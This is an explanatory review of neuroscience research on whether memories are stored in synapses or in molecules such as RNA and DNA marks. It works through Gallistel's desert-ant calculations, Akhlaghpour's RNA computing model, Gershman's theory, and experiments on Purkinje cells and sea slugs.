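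Siliciano, Minni and colleagues (July 2026) reported how flies remember a direction in *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*. Each fly walked on a ball in the dark, in a virtual world with a 50-millimetre-wide corridor of vinegar scent. The flies followed one edge of the corridor, repeatedly leaving the scent and coming back. When the researchers removed the corridor while a fly was outside it, the fly kept heading in the direction that had led back to the scent. One group of neurons began to signal that direction several seconds before the fly turned, and silencing the group made flies worse at following the edge.

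Siliciano and colleagues think the direction is stored as a wave in synaptic strengths, much as in Le Moël's model. But they did not observe those synapses changing, and the flies appeared to remember only direction, not distance. The experiment identifies a specific place to look for synaptic storage, but it does not rule out storage inside the cells.

Gallistel also objects that neural networks learn from sensory inputs, yet no sense organ detects distance as such. Nor does anyone teach an insect what a distance is. But path integration can provide the training signal. *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights* describes a robot that learned both the direction and the distance of home by using its own estimates of its movements as training targets.

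### Could an ant keep count in RNA?

Gallistel bases his case for molecular memory largely on a calculation about desert ants. These ants wander in search of food and then run straight home. They use the sun as a compass and count their steps to measure distance. Gallistel considers a one-kilometre trip that takes about an hour. At 1 millimetre per pace, the ant takes a million paces, and it has to update its north–south and east–west coordinates as it goes.

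RNA is a string of four kinds of unit, called nucleotides, so each nucleotide can carry 2 bits. With 21 bits, a cell could represent about 2.1 million values, enough to count a million paces in either direction. Cells build RNA at 10 to 100 nucleotides a second. Gallistel counts one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for each nucleotide, and concludes that storing the ant's location over the whole trip would use fewer than 100 ATP molecules. Sending a single spike along a fibre and passing the signal on uses about 100 million.

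These figures leave out most of the work. At a million paces an hour, the ant takes about 280 a second. A 21-bit string needs 11 nucleotides, which take between 0.1 and 1 second to write, and in that time the ant takes another 30 to 300 paces. Writing many strings at once would not remove the delay, because each total depends on the one before. Even if each pace were 10 millimetres long, the ant would take 28 a second, and the fastest writing would still lag about three paces behind.

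Gallistel's ATP figure of "less than 100" also covers only writing the coordinates once, which takes 22 nucleotides and so 22 ATP. Rewriting both after every pace would take 22 million ATP in total. That is still less than a quarter of what one spike uses, although it leaves out the ATP needed to read the old string, do the addition and break down strings no longer in use. RNA therefore keeps its energy advantage, and speed is a bigger problem for it than energy.

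There are several ways to rescue the proposal:

- **Count in batches.** Neurons could add up the paces in their electrical activity and update the RNA about once a second. The cell would then need only a few thousand writes an hour, but part of the running total would no longer be in RNA.
- **Change only the digits that differ.** A car's odometer usually turns only its last wheel. Counting upwards with four kinds of nucleotide would change an average of one and a third digits per pace, or about 370 a second for each coordinate. This is still almost four times Gallistel's fastest writing speed, and it would require molecular machinery that can edit a string and carry digits.
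- **Use switches that already exist.** Some proteins can flip between two states, perhaps faster than a cell can build a string. Gallistel suggested banks of molecular switches in 2015. But the 2021 paper counts it as an advantage of RNA that the cell makes it only when needed, while ready-made storage takes up space even when empty. Switches would give up that advantage.
- **Write only what needs to last.** The ant could keep its running total some other way and write to RNA only when it finds food. A second would then be fast enough.

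The last option fits what biologists know about insects. *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* reports that bumblebees keep several routes home in long-term memory while maintaining a running total, which they can copy into long-term memory when the old routes fail. *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* similarly proposes that an ant retrieves the stored location of a food site and compares it with its current position until the two match. RNA is therefore a more plausible place for a lasting record than for the running total, but Le Moël's synapses also provide a lasting record.

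Ants also remember views of their surroundings, which would be easier to record in RNA. Gallistel estimates that one view requires about 100 pixels of 3 to 8 bits each. At 2 bits per nucleotide, each pixel needs two to four nucleotides. Since no pixel depends on another, a hundred enzymes working in parallel could record the whole view in less than half a second.

Gallistel's calculation also assumes that the brain must produce a physically different object for each of the ant's positions. But an odometer with six wheels can show a million readings without producing anything new. The ant may not need millimetre precision either, since it can search for the entrance once it is within a metre of its nest. Recording its position to the nearest metre, up to a kilometre from the nest in each direction, takes about 2,000 values per coordinate, or 11 bits. Synaptic weights and other graded quantities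 are noisy, but they are much more likely to be able to distinguish 2,000 values than two million.

### What chilled ants remember

Gallistel thinks an ant's running total must be kept in a store that does not decay. In *Anesthesia disrupts distance, but not direction, of path integration memory*, Pisokas, Rossler and colleagues tested how well it lasts by chilling ants until they stopped moving, which also interrupts brain activity. According to Hempel de Ibarra's *Insect navigation*, the researchers caught Australian jack jumper ants at the foot of the trees where they feed, cooled them for 30 minutes and released them somewhere unfamiliar. The ants set off in the right direction for home but did not go as far as ants that had stayed warm. In another study, dung beetles did much the same after ten minutes on ice, but after an hour they lost the direction too.

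A memory that depended on signals circulating continuously around a circuit should not survive such an interruption. That idea also gets little support from the wiring of the fly's central complex, where *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* found little sign of the structured feedback connections that one model uses to store the route home. Pisokas and colleagues suggest that the ant's memory depends instead on a molecular process that neural activity triggers.

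The way the memory faded is difficult to reconcile with a coded string, so the result supports Gallistel less than it seems to. The team's simulations matched the ants best when cooling reduced all the stored values by the same proportion. Suppose an ant is 30 metres east and 40 metres north of its nest. Halving both values to 15 and 20 keeps the direction to the nest the same but reduces the distance from 50 metres to 25. The concentration of a molecule could fade like this, and so could a set of synaptic weights. Damage to strings of digits would usually change the two coordinates by different proportions, which would send the ant the wrong way. For example, the number 3,040 becomes 40 if it loses its first digit and 304 if it loses its last.

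Even without chilling, ants gradually lose track of the nest over hours and days when researchers keep them from going home, and their sense of distance seems to fade faster than their sense of direction. But their memories of landmarks can last a lifetime. So whatever holds the running total is probably graded and impermanent, and the argument for a stable molecular code has to rely on longer-lasting memories.

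### Learning across seconds and hours

Other objections concern how synapses change. In the standard experiments on Hebb's rule, a synapse changes only if the two neurons fire within about 40 to 60 milliseconds of each other. Yet Gershman notes that an animal can learn to avoid a sweet drink after a single illness that begins 12 hours after drinking it. A lingering taste probably doesn't explain this, because little of the sweetener is left in the body by then. Animals can even learn to avoid a drink because of its temperature, although the drink reaches body temperature soon after they swallow it.

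Some synaptic plasticity has a wider time window. Bittner, Milstein and colleagues (2017), in *Behavioral time scale synaptic plasticity underlies CA1 place fields*, found that a single burst of activity in a hippocampal neuron could strengthen inputs that arrived seconds before or after it. The Transmitter reports on a modelling study in which this rule accounted better than Hebb's rule for changes in the hippocampus of mice learning a virtual environment.

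Delays of hours are harder to explain. *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019) describes a process in which weak activity leaves a chemical tag on a synapse. If strong activity elsewhere on the cell then causes the cell to make new proteins, the tagged synapse can capture some of them and stay strong. This can link events hours apart. In taste learning with delays of up to three hours, the memory also depends on a lasting chemical change to an enzyme in the brain's taste area. Neither finding explains the 12-hour case, but together they show that 60 milliseconds is not a general limit on how far apart in time events can be for synapses to link them.

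Learning also depends more on relative than on absolute time. If the delay between a cue and an outcome doubles, animals learn about as fast as before, provided the gap between trials also doubles. Synaptic strengthening does not generally scale this way. In one experiment, bursts of stimulation five minutes apart strengthened synapses more than bursts with no gap, but bursts ten minutes apart did not. This is evidence against expecting a single synapse to behave like a whole animal, but a circuit of many neurons could depend on relative time even if none of its synapses did.

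Trettenbrein also objected that synaptic learning cannot explain memories that form in a single trial. Langille and Brown reply that a single session of avoidance training strengthens synapses in the hippocampus. They add that the brain releases chemicals such as dopamine in response to new or alarming events, and that these chemicals can make one experience enough to form a memory.

### Why animals link some events and ignore others

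An animal that falls ill an hour after drinking learns to avoid the drink, even though it has seen, heard and done many things since. If timing were all that mattered, it would avoid the most recent of those things instead. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave two groups of animals a taste at exactly the same time as lights and sounds. The animals that later became ill avoided the taste, while those that received an electric shock avoided the lights and sounds.

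The simplest synaptic explanation is that evolution has wired the brain so that taste neurons, but not visual ones, can form strong links with neurons that respond to illness. Gershman accepts that this selectivity does not rule out every synaptic theory, but adds that no one has studied these constraints systematically. Theories of molecular memory also have to explain the selectivity. Even if a neuron could record any event in its RNA, something would still have to make it record the taste, and not the lights, as the cause of the illness.

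### How a memory could outlast its parts

Most synaptic proteins have half-lives of only two to five days, according to Abraham and colleagues. At that rate, less than 2% of the original molecules would be left after a month. Dendritic spines also form and disappear. Estimates for the outer layers of the brain range from 4% of spines replaced in a month to 40% in eight days, partly because some methods of viewing the brain disturb it more than others. In the hippocampus, the average spine lasts one to two weeks.

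A pattern can survive even when all its parts are replaced, if the old parts pass it on to the new ones. CaMKII, a synaptic enzyme made of 12 similar units, may work this way. A unit that is switched on can switch on its neighbours, so in principle the cell could replace the units one at a time without losing the setting. Langille and Brown favour another enzyme, PKMζ, which keeps synapses strong and promotes its own production. The evidence for such molecules is mixed, and Gershman cites several studies in which memories or strengthened synapses did not need CaMKII to last.

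A network can also keep a memory while its weights change. If two inputs are always active together, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same effect as weights of 0.3 and 0.7, because each pair adds up to 1. Abraham and colleagues suggest that synapses might keep adjusting in this way as an animal learns new things, as long as the circuit still gives the right response to each input.

Much of the change in the size of spines appears to be random and unrelated to learning. If every weight drifts at random, spreading a memory over many synapses will slow its loss but not prevent it. Something has to correct the errors, and in several models the brain does this by replaying the memory from time to time, which strengthens the synapses that have weakened. Gershman concludes that ordinary turnover is "surmountable" for synaptic theories, but finds it harder to reconcile them with reports that memories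 survive when an insect's brain is rebuilt during metamorphosis.

The objection also applies to RNA, because cells constantly break it down and make more. A lifelong memory in RNA would need a system for copying the string before it decayed. The chemical tags on DNA that Fitch describes would last longer, but they lack the rapid writing that made RNA an attractive candidate for storing the ant's memories.

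### From doubts about synapses to molecules

Evidence against synapses does not by itself show that molecules store memories. Trettenbrein, in a passage that Discover quoted, conceded that the field was "still lacking a coherent alternative". Cells can store and read coded information in DNA and RNA, but the known code specifies proteins and helps to control when cells make them. Using such a code for memories raises the translation problem that Fitch described, and neurons would also have to do arithmetic on the coded strings. Gallistel cites Hessameddin Akhlaghpour's theoretical model of computation with RNA, but he has not identified the code that neurons would use for a distance or a duration.

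A molecular theory of memory also has to explain what synaptic plasticity is for. Gallistel accepts that plasticity occurs but not that it stores memories. Gershman finds this odd, because plasticity may account for roughly 10% of the cortex's energy use, and interfering with it changes how animals behave. One possible answer is that animals need synapses to use memories stored elsewhere. In that case, experiments that seem to erase a memory by weakening synapses might only have blocked access to it.

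## How could molecules inside a neuron store and process information?

Gallistel argues that molecules store memories but has not said how a neuron would use them, and other researchers have tried to explain how it could. A memory molecule must have at least two distinguishable forms. Brain activity must be able to select one, and something in the cell must respond differently to each. The selected form, or copies of it, must last as long as the memory. The main candidates are proteins that act as switches, chemical marks on DNA and the proteins that package it, and strings of RNA.

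### Proteins that keep themselves switched on

The simplest symbol is a protein that is either on or off. In 1984 Francis Crick described how such a switch could outlast its own parts. As Gershman explains, Crick's switch is a pair of protein units, and an enzyme can attach a chemical tag to either unit only if the other already has one. A pair with no tags therefore stays off. A pair with two tags stays on even when one unit is replaced, because the enzyme soon tags the new unit.

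To write to the switch, a strong signal would have to tag a unit by some other route. The cell would read the switch through its effects, for instance if only a tagged pair could activate another protein.

The switch lasts longer when the enzyme makes repairs faster. Suppose each unit survives for three days on average and a repair takes an hour. The switch fails only if the second unit decays before the first is repaired, which would happen after about 108 days on average. If repairs take a minute, the average rises to almost 18 years.

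Each switch holds one bit, and its significance depends on what that bit controls. A switch at a synapse, such as the enzyme CaMKII, could simply keep the synaptic weight steady, which is the weak form of the molecular hypothesis. The strong form requires switches that hold information not stored in the weights.

### Marks on DNA and its packaging

The chemical marks on DNA that Fitch describes include methyl groups, which enzymes attach. A methyl group near the start of a gene usually reduces the cell's use of that gene. The pattern of marks therefore leads the cell to make more of some proteins and less of others. Tags on histones, the proteins that package DNA, have similar effects.

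Some of these marks last for weeks. Gershman describes a 2010 experiment by Miller and colleagues, in which animals learned to fear a place where they had received shocks. One gene in the prefrontal cortex still had extra methyl groups 30 days later. When the researchers then blocked the enzymes that attach methyl groups, the animals showed less fear.

The biologist Robin Holliday pointed out in 1999 that 30 methylation sites could form more than a billion patterns. Thirty sites store only 30 bits, but the genome has millions of sites. If each could vary independently, a million of them would hold 125 kilobytes, more than ten times Fitch's highest figure for the synaptic weights on one neuron.

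No one knows what the patterns would mean, though, and Gershman calls this missing "codebook" the major gap in the theory. Most neuroscientists think the marks affect memory by controlling the supply of proteins that synapses need, and Miller's result fits that view too. A neuron also has thousands of synapses but only one nucleus, so while a mark there can change which proteins the cell makes, something else has to direct those proteins to the right synapses.

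### Strings of RNA

RNA carries information in the order of its nucleotides. Cells can read RNA by translating it into protein or by pairing it with another strand. They normally make RNA by copying DNA, which only reproduces a sequence the cell already has. To record an experience, a neuron would have to edit the copy or build a new sequence in response to activity. Critics pointed out as early as 1962 that the known route from DNA to protein offered few opportunities for this. Biologists have since found many kinds of RNA that do not code for proteins, which weakens this objection, but no one has shown that any of them stores what an animal has learned in its sequence.

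RNA also decays quickly. Akhlaghpour (2020), in *An RNA-Based Theory of Natural Universal Computation*, gives an average half-life of about seven hours, which would leave about 9% of the molecules after a day and fewer than one in ten million after a week. Akhlaghpour suggests that neurons might copy important strings back into DNA, which can last a lifetime. Enzymes that copy RNA into DNA exist, and one group has shown this copying in mature neurons grown in culture. A report that healthy adult human neurons rearrange their genes is still disputed. None of this evidence shows that experience determines the sequence written into the DNA.

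### How RNA could compute

Akhlaghpour proposes a way for RNA to process information as well as store it. It uses combinatory logic, a system from the 1920s that computes by rewriting strings of symbols. Each instruction acts on the terms that follow it. Four instructions are enough to compute anything a digital computer can, given enough time and memory.

| Instruction | Effect | Nearest known process in cells |
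|---|---|---|
| F x y → y | Deletes a term | Cells routinely cut pieces out of RNA |
| C x y z → x z y | Swaps two terms | Several studies report RNA with its pieces in a new order, though some of the evidence is in dispute |
| W x y → x y y | Copies a term | Plants and nematodes have enzymes that copy RNA; humans and fruit flies lack them, but some viruses get their host's ordinary RNA-making enzyme to do it |
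| B x y z → x (y z) | Groups two terms | Would require inserting a piece of double-stranded RNA, which no one has documented in cells |

Suppose a strand reads C F a b, where a and b are pieces of RNA that would trigger different responses. An enzyme binds to the sequence that stands for C. Following the rule for C, it removes C and swaps a and b, leaving F b a. Akhlaghpour estimates that a swap takes three cuts and three joins. A second enzyme then binds to F and makes one cut, which discards F and b and leaves a.

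F works as "false" because it selects the second of two options. Adding C reverses the selection, so "C F" works as "true". The strand C F a b therefore means "if true, do a; otherwise do b", and the enzymes have carried out this instruction in two steps.

Brackets are harder to process because, if b were a long group of terms, the second enzyme would have to find the end of the group, even if it contained smaller groups. In Akhlaghpour's model, the opening and closing brackets are complementary sequences, such as GGCA and UGCC, which stick together and fold the strand into a hairpin. This brings the two ends of the group side by side, so an enzyme can remove the whole group by cutting at the base of the hairpin.

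A later version of the model drops the copying step. The cell keeps making new RNA strands from DNA through ordinary transcription, and matching sequences guide one strand into another, much as a program calls a subroutine. Apart from transcription, this version needs only cutting and joining. Akhlaghpour used it to design a program that adds whole numbers of any size. Adding 6 and 2 takes at least four copies of a 2,518-nucleotide strand and five copies of a 202-nucleotide strand.

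Cutting, joining and transcription are known processes. The conjecture is that certain sequences stand for instructions, and that enzymes bind to them and make the right cuts at the right distance. RNA would also have to fold reliably, but an estimated 20–50% of the RNAs that code for proteins can fold in more than one way. Akhlaghpour replies that other molecules could hold the correct folds in place, and that a cell could run a program many times and use the most common answer.

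Akhlaghpour is motivated partly by the fact that a network of fixed size cannot solve every problem a computer can. A machine that checks whether brackets balance in strings of any length needs memory that can grow with the string, as an RNA strand can. But people lose track of deeply nested brackets unless they write them down, so it isn't clear that animals need unlimited working memory.

The theory predicts that neurons contain RNA whose sequence differs greatly from the DNA it came from, and that these differences affect behaviour. Researchers may have missed such RNA because their software usually discards sequences that do not match the genome. Akhlaghpour would consider the theory false if scientists could delete most non-coding DNA, or replace it with random sequences, without completely disrupting thought and development. If these changes did disrupt them, that would be only weak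 evidence for the theory, because some non-coding DNA controls genes and losing it would harm cells even if the theory were false.

### Facts in molecules, inferences in synapses

Gershman gives both molecules and synapses a place in memory. Molecules hold a model of how the world produces sensations, and synapses hold a fast procedure for working backwards from sensations to their causes. Statisticians call the first a generative model, and Gershman writes it as:

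p(x, z, θ) = p(x | z, θ) × p(z | θ) × p(θ)

Here x is what the animal senses, z is the hidden cause, and θ is the learned facts that link them. From right to left, the terms are the probability of the facts, the probability of a cause given those facts, and the probability of a sensation given the cause and the facts.

Suppose someone looks out in the morning and sees a wet street. It rains on 20% of nights, and rain leaves the street wet 90% of the time. On dry nights, a cleaning lorry wets the street 10% of the time. The probability of rain and a wet street is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of a dry night and a wet street is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that it rained is therefore 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%.

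Exact calculations of this kind become impractical when there are many possible causes. In Gershman's theory, the brain instead learns synaptic weights that map "wet street" directly to "probably rain". He proposes that the percentages themselves are stored in the nucleus, as marks that control which RNA the cell makes.

The two stores interact during learning. When a neuron selects a cause, signals for the sensation and the cause bind to RNA, and another molecule indicates how well they fit the stored facts. This score is the logarithm of the combined probability, so "rain" scores log 0.18 (about −1.7) and "no rain" scores log 0.08 (about −2.5). The neuron uses the score, its inputs and its firing to adjust its synapses so that the shortcut agrees better with the facts.

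Suppose the lorry now comes on half of all dry nights. The chance of rain given a wet street falls to 0.18 / 0.58, or about 31%. Someone who knows about the new schedule might still think "rain" at first glance, because the shortcut still reflects the old schedule.

People seem to learn shortcuts like this. Gershman cites a 2020 study by Dasgupta and colleagues, who gave participants a series of problems in which the background frequency of each cause was of little use. The participants learned to ignore it, and then made mistakes on problems where it mattered. But this result does not show where the brain stores the facts. Earlier theories with the same two parts put both in synapses, and Gershman mainly departs from them by moving one part into molecules.

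The theory makes different predictions from a purely synaptic account:

- **Destroying synapses.** If the synapses behind the shortcut disappeared but the nuclei kept their marks, the person could regain the shortcut without observing any more rain or lorries. On a synaptic account, the facts would be gone too, unless other synapses also held them.
- **Changing the marks.** If scientists altered the marks that represent how often the lorry comes, the person's judgements about wet streets should gradually shift to match, without any new evidence from the street. If the marks only supported synapses, altering them might weaken the memory but should not teach a specific falsehood.
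- **Moving the molecules.** RNA could in principle carry a learned fact from one animal to another, as some researchers think it has in sea slugs.

The second test would be the most convincing, but no one can run it without the codebook.

Gershman describes the theory as "just a sketch", and several of its parts are hypothetical. No one has identified the molecule that would signal the score. The learning rule needs settings that can change gradually, but each mark is usually either present or absent. Gershman suggests that the fraction of sites with a mark could serve as the setting. The neuron must also sense its inputs separately from their synaptic weights, and Gershman proposes that it does this through synapses that have NMDA receptors but lack AMPA receptors. The NMDA receptors at these synapses would open only if other inputs raised the voltage enough.

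### Neurons with many chemical states

*Multi-State Neurons* (Worden, 2025) proposes that molecules temporarily reconfigure a neuron rather than store lasting facts. Signals at certain synapses would release chemical messengers inside the cell, and these would travel to the cell body and trigger reactions there. Other messengers would then travel out along the dendrites and switch off selected synapses. With N kinds of messenger, each present or absent, a neuron could have up to 2ᴺ states, so ten kinds would allow 1,024. The same wiring could therefore act as many different circuits at different times.

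Worden's case rests partly on the wiring of the fruit fly brain, where the average neuron receives input from about 53 others, each typically supplying about 2% of that neuron's input synapses. Worden argues that the other inputs would drown out any one signal unless most synapses were switched off. But they would be noise only if the neuron needed to pick out one input at a time. A point neuron is designed to combine many weak inputs, and learning can give the useful ones larger weights.

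Speed is another problem. Worden gives a dendrite's length as 500 micrometres and the speed of transport as up to 10 micrometres a second, so a message from the tip takes at least 50 seconds to reach the cell body, and a reply takes just as long. Worden accepts that this may be too slow for immediate reactions but suggests it could help with memory and learning. Yet the main worked example is object recognition, in which a neuron's chemical state helps to represent how an object's parts fit together. People can recognize several different objects in a few seconds, much faster than these states could change. Worden says no new experimental evidence supports the proposal.

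### From spikes to molecules and back

To guide behaviour, a molecular memory must be linked to the neuron's spikes. Calcium provides part of the link from spikes to molecules. When it enters an active neuron, it sets off signals that can change which genes the cell uses. These signals can record that the neuron was active, and perhaps how strongly. But storing a distance such as "300 metres" in RNA would require one system to convert a pattern of spikes into a particular RNA sequence and another to convert the sequence back into spikes.

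The psychologist Thomas Landauer proposed an early version of this idea in 1964. As Gershman describes it, a firing neuron would take in RNA from neighbouring support cells. That RNA would change the neuron's proteins, tuning it to respond to a particular frequency of input. Landauer did not explain how spikes would select the right RNA.

More recently, Tee and Taylor (2021), in *What If Memory Information is Stored Inside the Neuron*, assume that neurons send stored values as the time between two spikes. They based a simulation on recordings of a ferret neuron that had learned to pause for about 200 milliseconds. The simulated pauses of one neuron had a standard deviation of about 35 milliseconds. If the neurons' errors were independent, averaging five neurons reduced this to about 15 milliseconds, and averaging 50 reduced it to about 5.

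With timing noise of 5 milliseconds, an interval of up to a second could reliably carry one of about 50 values if neighbouring values were 20 milliseconds apart. Four such intervals could carry more than six million combinations, enough for one of the 21-bit coordinates in Gallistel's ant calculation. Noise therefore does not rule out sending precise numbers by spikes. But the proposal assumes that a molecule can set the length of the interval.

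### Are molecules fast enough?

Molecules react quickly over short distances and slowly over long ones. The time a molecule takes to diffuse grows with the square of the distance:

time ≈ distance² / (2 × diffusion rate)

A protein that diffuses at 10 square micrometres a second, a plausible rate inside a cell, takes about a twentieth of a second to travel 1 micrometre and about three and a half hours to travel 500. The cell's transport system can carry it 500 micrometres in under a minute, but that is still thousands of times slower than a spike.

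Transcription is fast enough that a cell could write information at about the speed of human speech if it could control the RNA sequence. At the rates Akhlaghpour gives, a cell writes 36 to 200 bits a second, and speech carries roughly 40.

Processing the string is much slower. In Akhlaghpour's model, adding two numbers takes about 10,000 cuts and joins. The spliceosome, the machinery that normally cuts pieces out of RNA, needs about 30 seconds for two cuts and a join. At that rate, the addition would take about 28 hours if the steps happened one after another, and more than 90% of ordinary RNA would have decayed by then. Some versions of the model allow many edits at once, which would shorten the time. Akhlaghpour concludes that cells would need either much faster editing or more efficient programs.

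A brain could avoid much of the delay by using molecules only for slow tasks. Neurons might use molecular records to set their synapses in advance and then rely on the synapses for split-second decisions, much as a computer copies data from a disk into faster memory before working on it. Gershman's theory divides the work in a similar way, although the molecules must still respond quickly enough to guide changes at the synapses. Synapses would then have a large role, even if they are not the permanent store.

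### Is there a digital computer inside the cell?

In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, the philosopher Piccinini (2025) argues that nothing supports the idea that neurons contain digital computers. Piccinini accepts that RNA has a digital structure and that Akhlaghpour has shown how it could compute. But almost anything with enough parts can compute if someone arranges and controls it carefully. McCulloch and Pitts showed that simplified neurons could form logic circuits, but this did not mean that real neurons form them.

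Piccinini's first objection is that a digital computer needs precise control, and no one has found such control over RNA in neurons. This objection is weaker against Akhlaghpour's design than against a conventional computer, because the enzymes work independently, without a clock or a central processor, and in some versions the order of the edits does not affect the answer. But the enzymes would still have to make the right cuts thousands of times in a row.

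Piccinini also points out that spikes drive muscles and carry most messages between neurons. He argues that spikes are not digital symbols, because they carry information in their rate and timing, which vary continuously. A molecular computer would therefore have to convert incoming spikes into a form it can use, then convert its results back into spikes. Phones convert continuous sound into digits and back, so this requirement doesn't rule out a molecular computer, but biologists would also have to find the converter.

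Piccinini thinks long-term memory involves more than synapses. Molecules might record which genes a neuron should use, which neurons it should connect to, and perhaps how strong those connections should be. A neuron could then rebuild its synapses after losing them. This would explain how a memory might outlast its synapses, and it would not require neurons to do arithmetic on RNA.

### Is molecular storage 13 orders of magnitude cheaper?

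The most striking claim for molecules is that computing with spikes takes roughly ten trillion times as much energy as computing with molecules inside a cell, as a 2021 article by Gershman, Gallistel and two colleagues estimated. Tee and Taylor (2021), in *Where is Memory Information Stored in the Brain?*, quote this figure and take it to mean that synaptic memory needs ten trillion times as much energy as molecular memory, but the original estimate is for computing, not storage.

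The gap for storage is much smaller. Gershman's later paper estimates that adding a nucleotide, which stores 2 bits, uses one ATP, as in Gallistel's calculation, and that changing a synapse, which stores 4 or 5 bits, uses about 10,000. Writing a bit to a synapse therefore takes 4,000 to 5,000 times as much energy as writing it to RNA. Upkeep could reduce RNA's advantage, because a cell would have to replace a string with a seven-hour half-life almost 900 times to keep it for a year. Synapses need upkeep too, so a fair comparison would have to include both.

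Even for computing, an energy difference of 13 orders of magnitude is hard to reconcile with Gallistel's own figures, in which a spike uses only eight orders of magnitude more energy than a nucleotide. To reach 13, a computation would need 100,000 spikes for every ATP it would use if molecules did the computing.

A complete molecular computation also takes far more energy than adding one nucleotide. In Akhlaghpour's model, the strands needed to add 6 and 2 contain about 11,000 nucleotides. At one ATP per nucleotide and one for each of the roughly 10,000 cuts and joins, the addition would use about 21,000 ATP, not counting the enzymes. A single spike uses 100 million ATP, almost 5,000 times as much, and a circuit of neurons might need many spikes to do the same addition. But the neuron would still have to spike to send the answer to other neurons, so molecular computing would save energy mainly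 by letting neurons send fewer spikes.

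## Which experiments suggest that memory survives outside synapses?

No one has decoded a memory from a molecule, so the evidence for molecular memory is indirect. Some researchers have bypassed or reversed the synaptic changes that are thought to hold a memory, then tested whether the memory remained. Others have looked for learning in cells without synapses.

### A neuron that learns when to pause

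The strongest evidence that one neuron can store a quantity comes from Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry all the output of the cerebellum's outer layer. If a neutral signal repeatedly comes a fixed time before a threat to the eye, an animal learns to blink just before the threat is due. Purkinje cells control the timing. They normally fire 40 to 80 times a second, which holds the blink back. Once the animal is trained, they briefly stop firing after the signal, and the animal blinks.

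The usual explanation is that the surrounding network handles the timing. According to *A Purkinje cell Timing Mechanism* (Johansson, 2015), most models assume that the signal activates different groups of upstream neurons at different times. If the threat always comes 300 milliseconds after the signal, learning changes the synapses of the group active at about that time. Each synapse then needs only an ordinary weight, because the network supplies the delay.

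Johansson and four colleagues had tested this explanation in *Memory trace and timing mechanism localized to cerebellar Purkinje cells* (2014). They disconnected the forebrains of ferrets, since the cerebellum and brainstem can learn the blink without them. Instead of using a natural signal, they stimulated the parallel fibres, which form synapses directly on the Purkinje cell. After a fixed delay they stimulated the climbing fibre, a second input that normally carries the signal of the threat. Nothing in the first input marked the passage of time, yet the cells learned to pause at the right moment. *Encoding Temporal Features of Skilled Movements* reports that the cells' firing was lowest about 75 milliseconds before the second stimulus was due, whichever interval the researchers had used in training.

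Parallel fibres also excite nearby inhibitory neurons, and these neurons might have produced the delay. *Quantitative properties of the creation and activation of a cell-intrinsic duration-encoding engram* (Gallistel, Johansson and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team ruled this out. Stimulating parallel fibres that don't contact the recorded cell strongly inhibits it through these neurons. A drug dose large enough to block this inhibition left the learned pause intact. A different drug, which blocks the glutamate receptor mGluR7 at the parallel-fibre synapse, prevented the pause.

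Gallistel and colleagues also reanalysed the recordings one trial at a time. In one experiment they followed ten cells for up to four hours, with a trial every 15 seconds and the first stimulus applied one step further upstream. On each trial the pause was a single long gap between two spikes, with an abrupt start, although averages over many trials had made it look gradual. The pause started and ended later when the training interval was longer. A single volley of input triggered the whole pause, and further volleys did not change it, so continuing input did not control its timing.

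The interval may still be stored in the synapses, though not as a weight. *A biochemical mechanism for time-encoding memory formation within individual synapses* proposes that each Purkinje synapse stores a time. The mGluR7 result fits both this proposal and storage deeper in the cell, because the receptor is at the synapse and the drug would stop the signal in either case. Johansson suggests that the cell selects from a limited set of regulatory proteins, which start and stop a chain of reactions after the right delays. Those proteins could be almost anywhere in the cell.

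It is also unclear how much a normal brain relies on this ability. *Cerebellar Time and Relative Time* (2026) lists both timing by networks of upstream neurons and the learned pauses of Purkinje cells. Johansson's team showed that a cell can learn an interval without patterned input, but it may also receive such input in everyday learning.

The amount of information is small. The training intervals ranged from 150 to 450 milliseconds. If pauses vary as much as they did in Tee and Taylor's simulation, that range fits about five values spaced 70 milliseconds apart, or a little over 2 bits. The cell also used its interval for only one purpose. Gallistel's argument requires that another circuit be able to retrieve the interval for a new computation, and no one has shown this.

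### A memory that returned after its synapses had gone

The sea slug *Aplysia* pulls in its siphon when something touches it. Shocks to the tail make the slug keep its siphon in for much longer, a simple kind of learning called sensitization. Sensitization involves stronger connections between sensory and motor neurons, partly because the sensory neurons grow new contacts. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2014), in *Reinstatement of long-term memory following erasure of its behavioral and synaptic expression*, tested whether the memory depends on those contacts.

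They first grew pairs of cells in dishes, each with one sensory and one motor neuron. They trained the pairs with five pulses of serotonin, the chemical that causes sensitization in the animal. A day later, they gave some pairs one more pulse as a reminder, followed by anisomycin, which stops cells from making proteins. Earlier work had shown that this combination reverses the strengthening of the connection. The table shows the average number of contacts as a percentage of the number before training, for groups of 21 to 26 pairs.

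| Pairs of neurons | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 110% | 109% |
| Trained | 193% | 198% |
| Trained, then given the reminder and the drug at 24 hours | 180% | 124% |

Between 24 and 48 hours, the treated pairs lost 68% of the new contacts and 56% of the original ones, while growing some others. The number of contacts returned nearly to its starting level, but many of them were different, so the drug had not simply removed the contacts that training had added. Even untrained pairs lost 43% of their original contacts in the first day and replaced them.

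Chen and colleagues then used whole animals. Two days after five bouts of tail shocks, a touch made trained animals withdraw the siphon for nearly a minute, compared with 2.5 seconds in untrained ones. A reminder followed by anisomycin cut the withdrawal to about 5 seconds. A day after three more bouts of shocks, 11 of the treated animals withdrew for an average of 57 seconds. Three bouts had no lasting effect on 12 previously untrained animals. The researchers got a similar result when they erased the memory with chelerythrine, a drug that blocks an enzyme thought to keep synapses strong.

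Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The memory might have survived outside the synapses, perhaps in the nucleus, so that synapses only express it. Or the treatment might have erased the memory but left a "primer", a change that makes relearning easier.

Another of their experiments makes the primer plausible. They gave untrained animals a drug that keeps acetyl tags on histones, which generally makes genes easier to read. After three bouts of shocks, these animals withdrew for 60 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for animals that had the shocks without the drug, although each group had only four animals. So a broad change in gene activity can make weak training effective in an animal with no earlier training. If the first training left a change of this kind, the memory would seem to return even though only a readiness to learn had survived.

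The acetyl tags are unlikely to be the memory. The same drug stopped chelerythrine from erasing sensitization, which suggests that chelerythrine works by removing the tags. Since the memory could return after chelerythrine, Chen and colleagues think DNA methylation is a better candidate.

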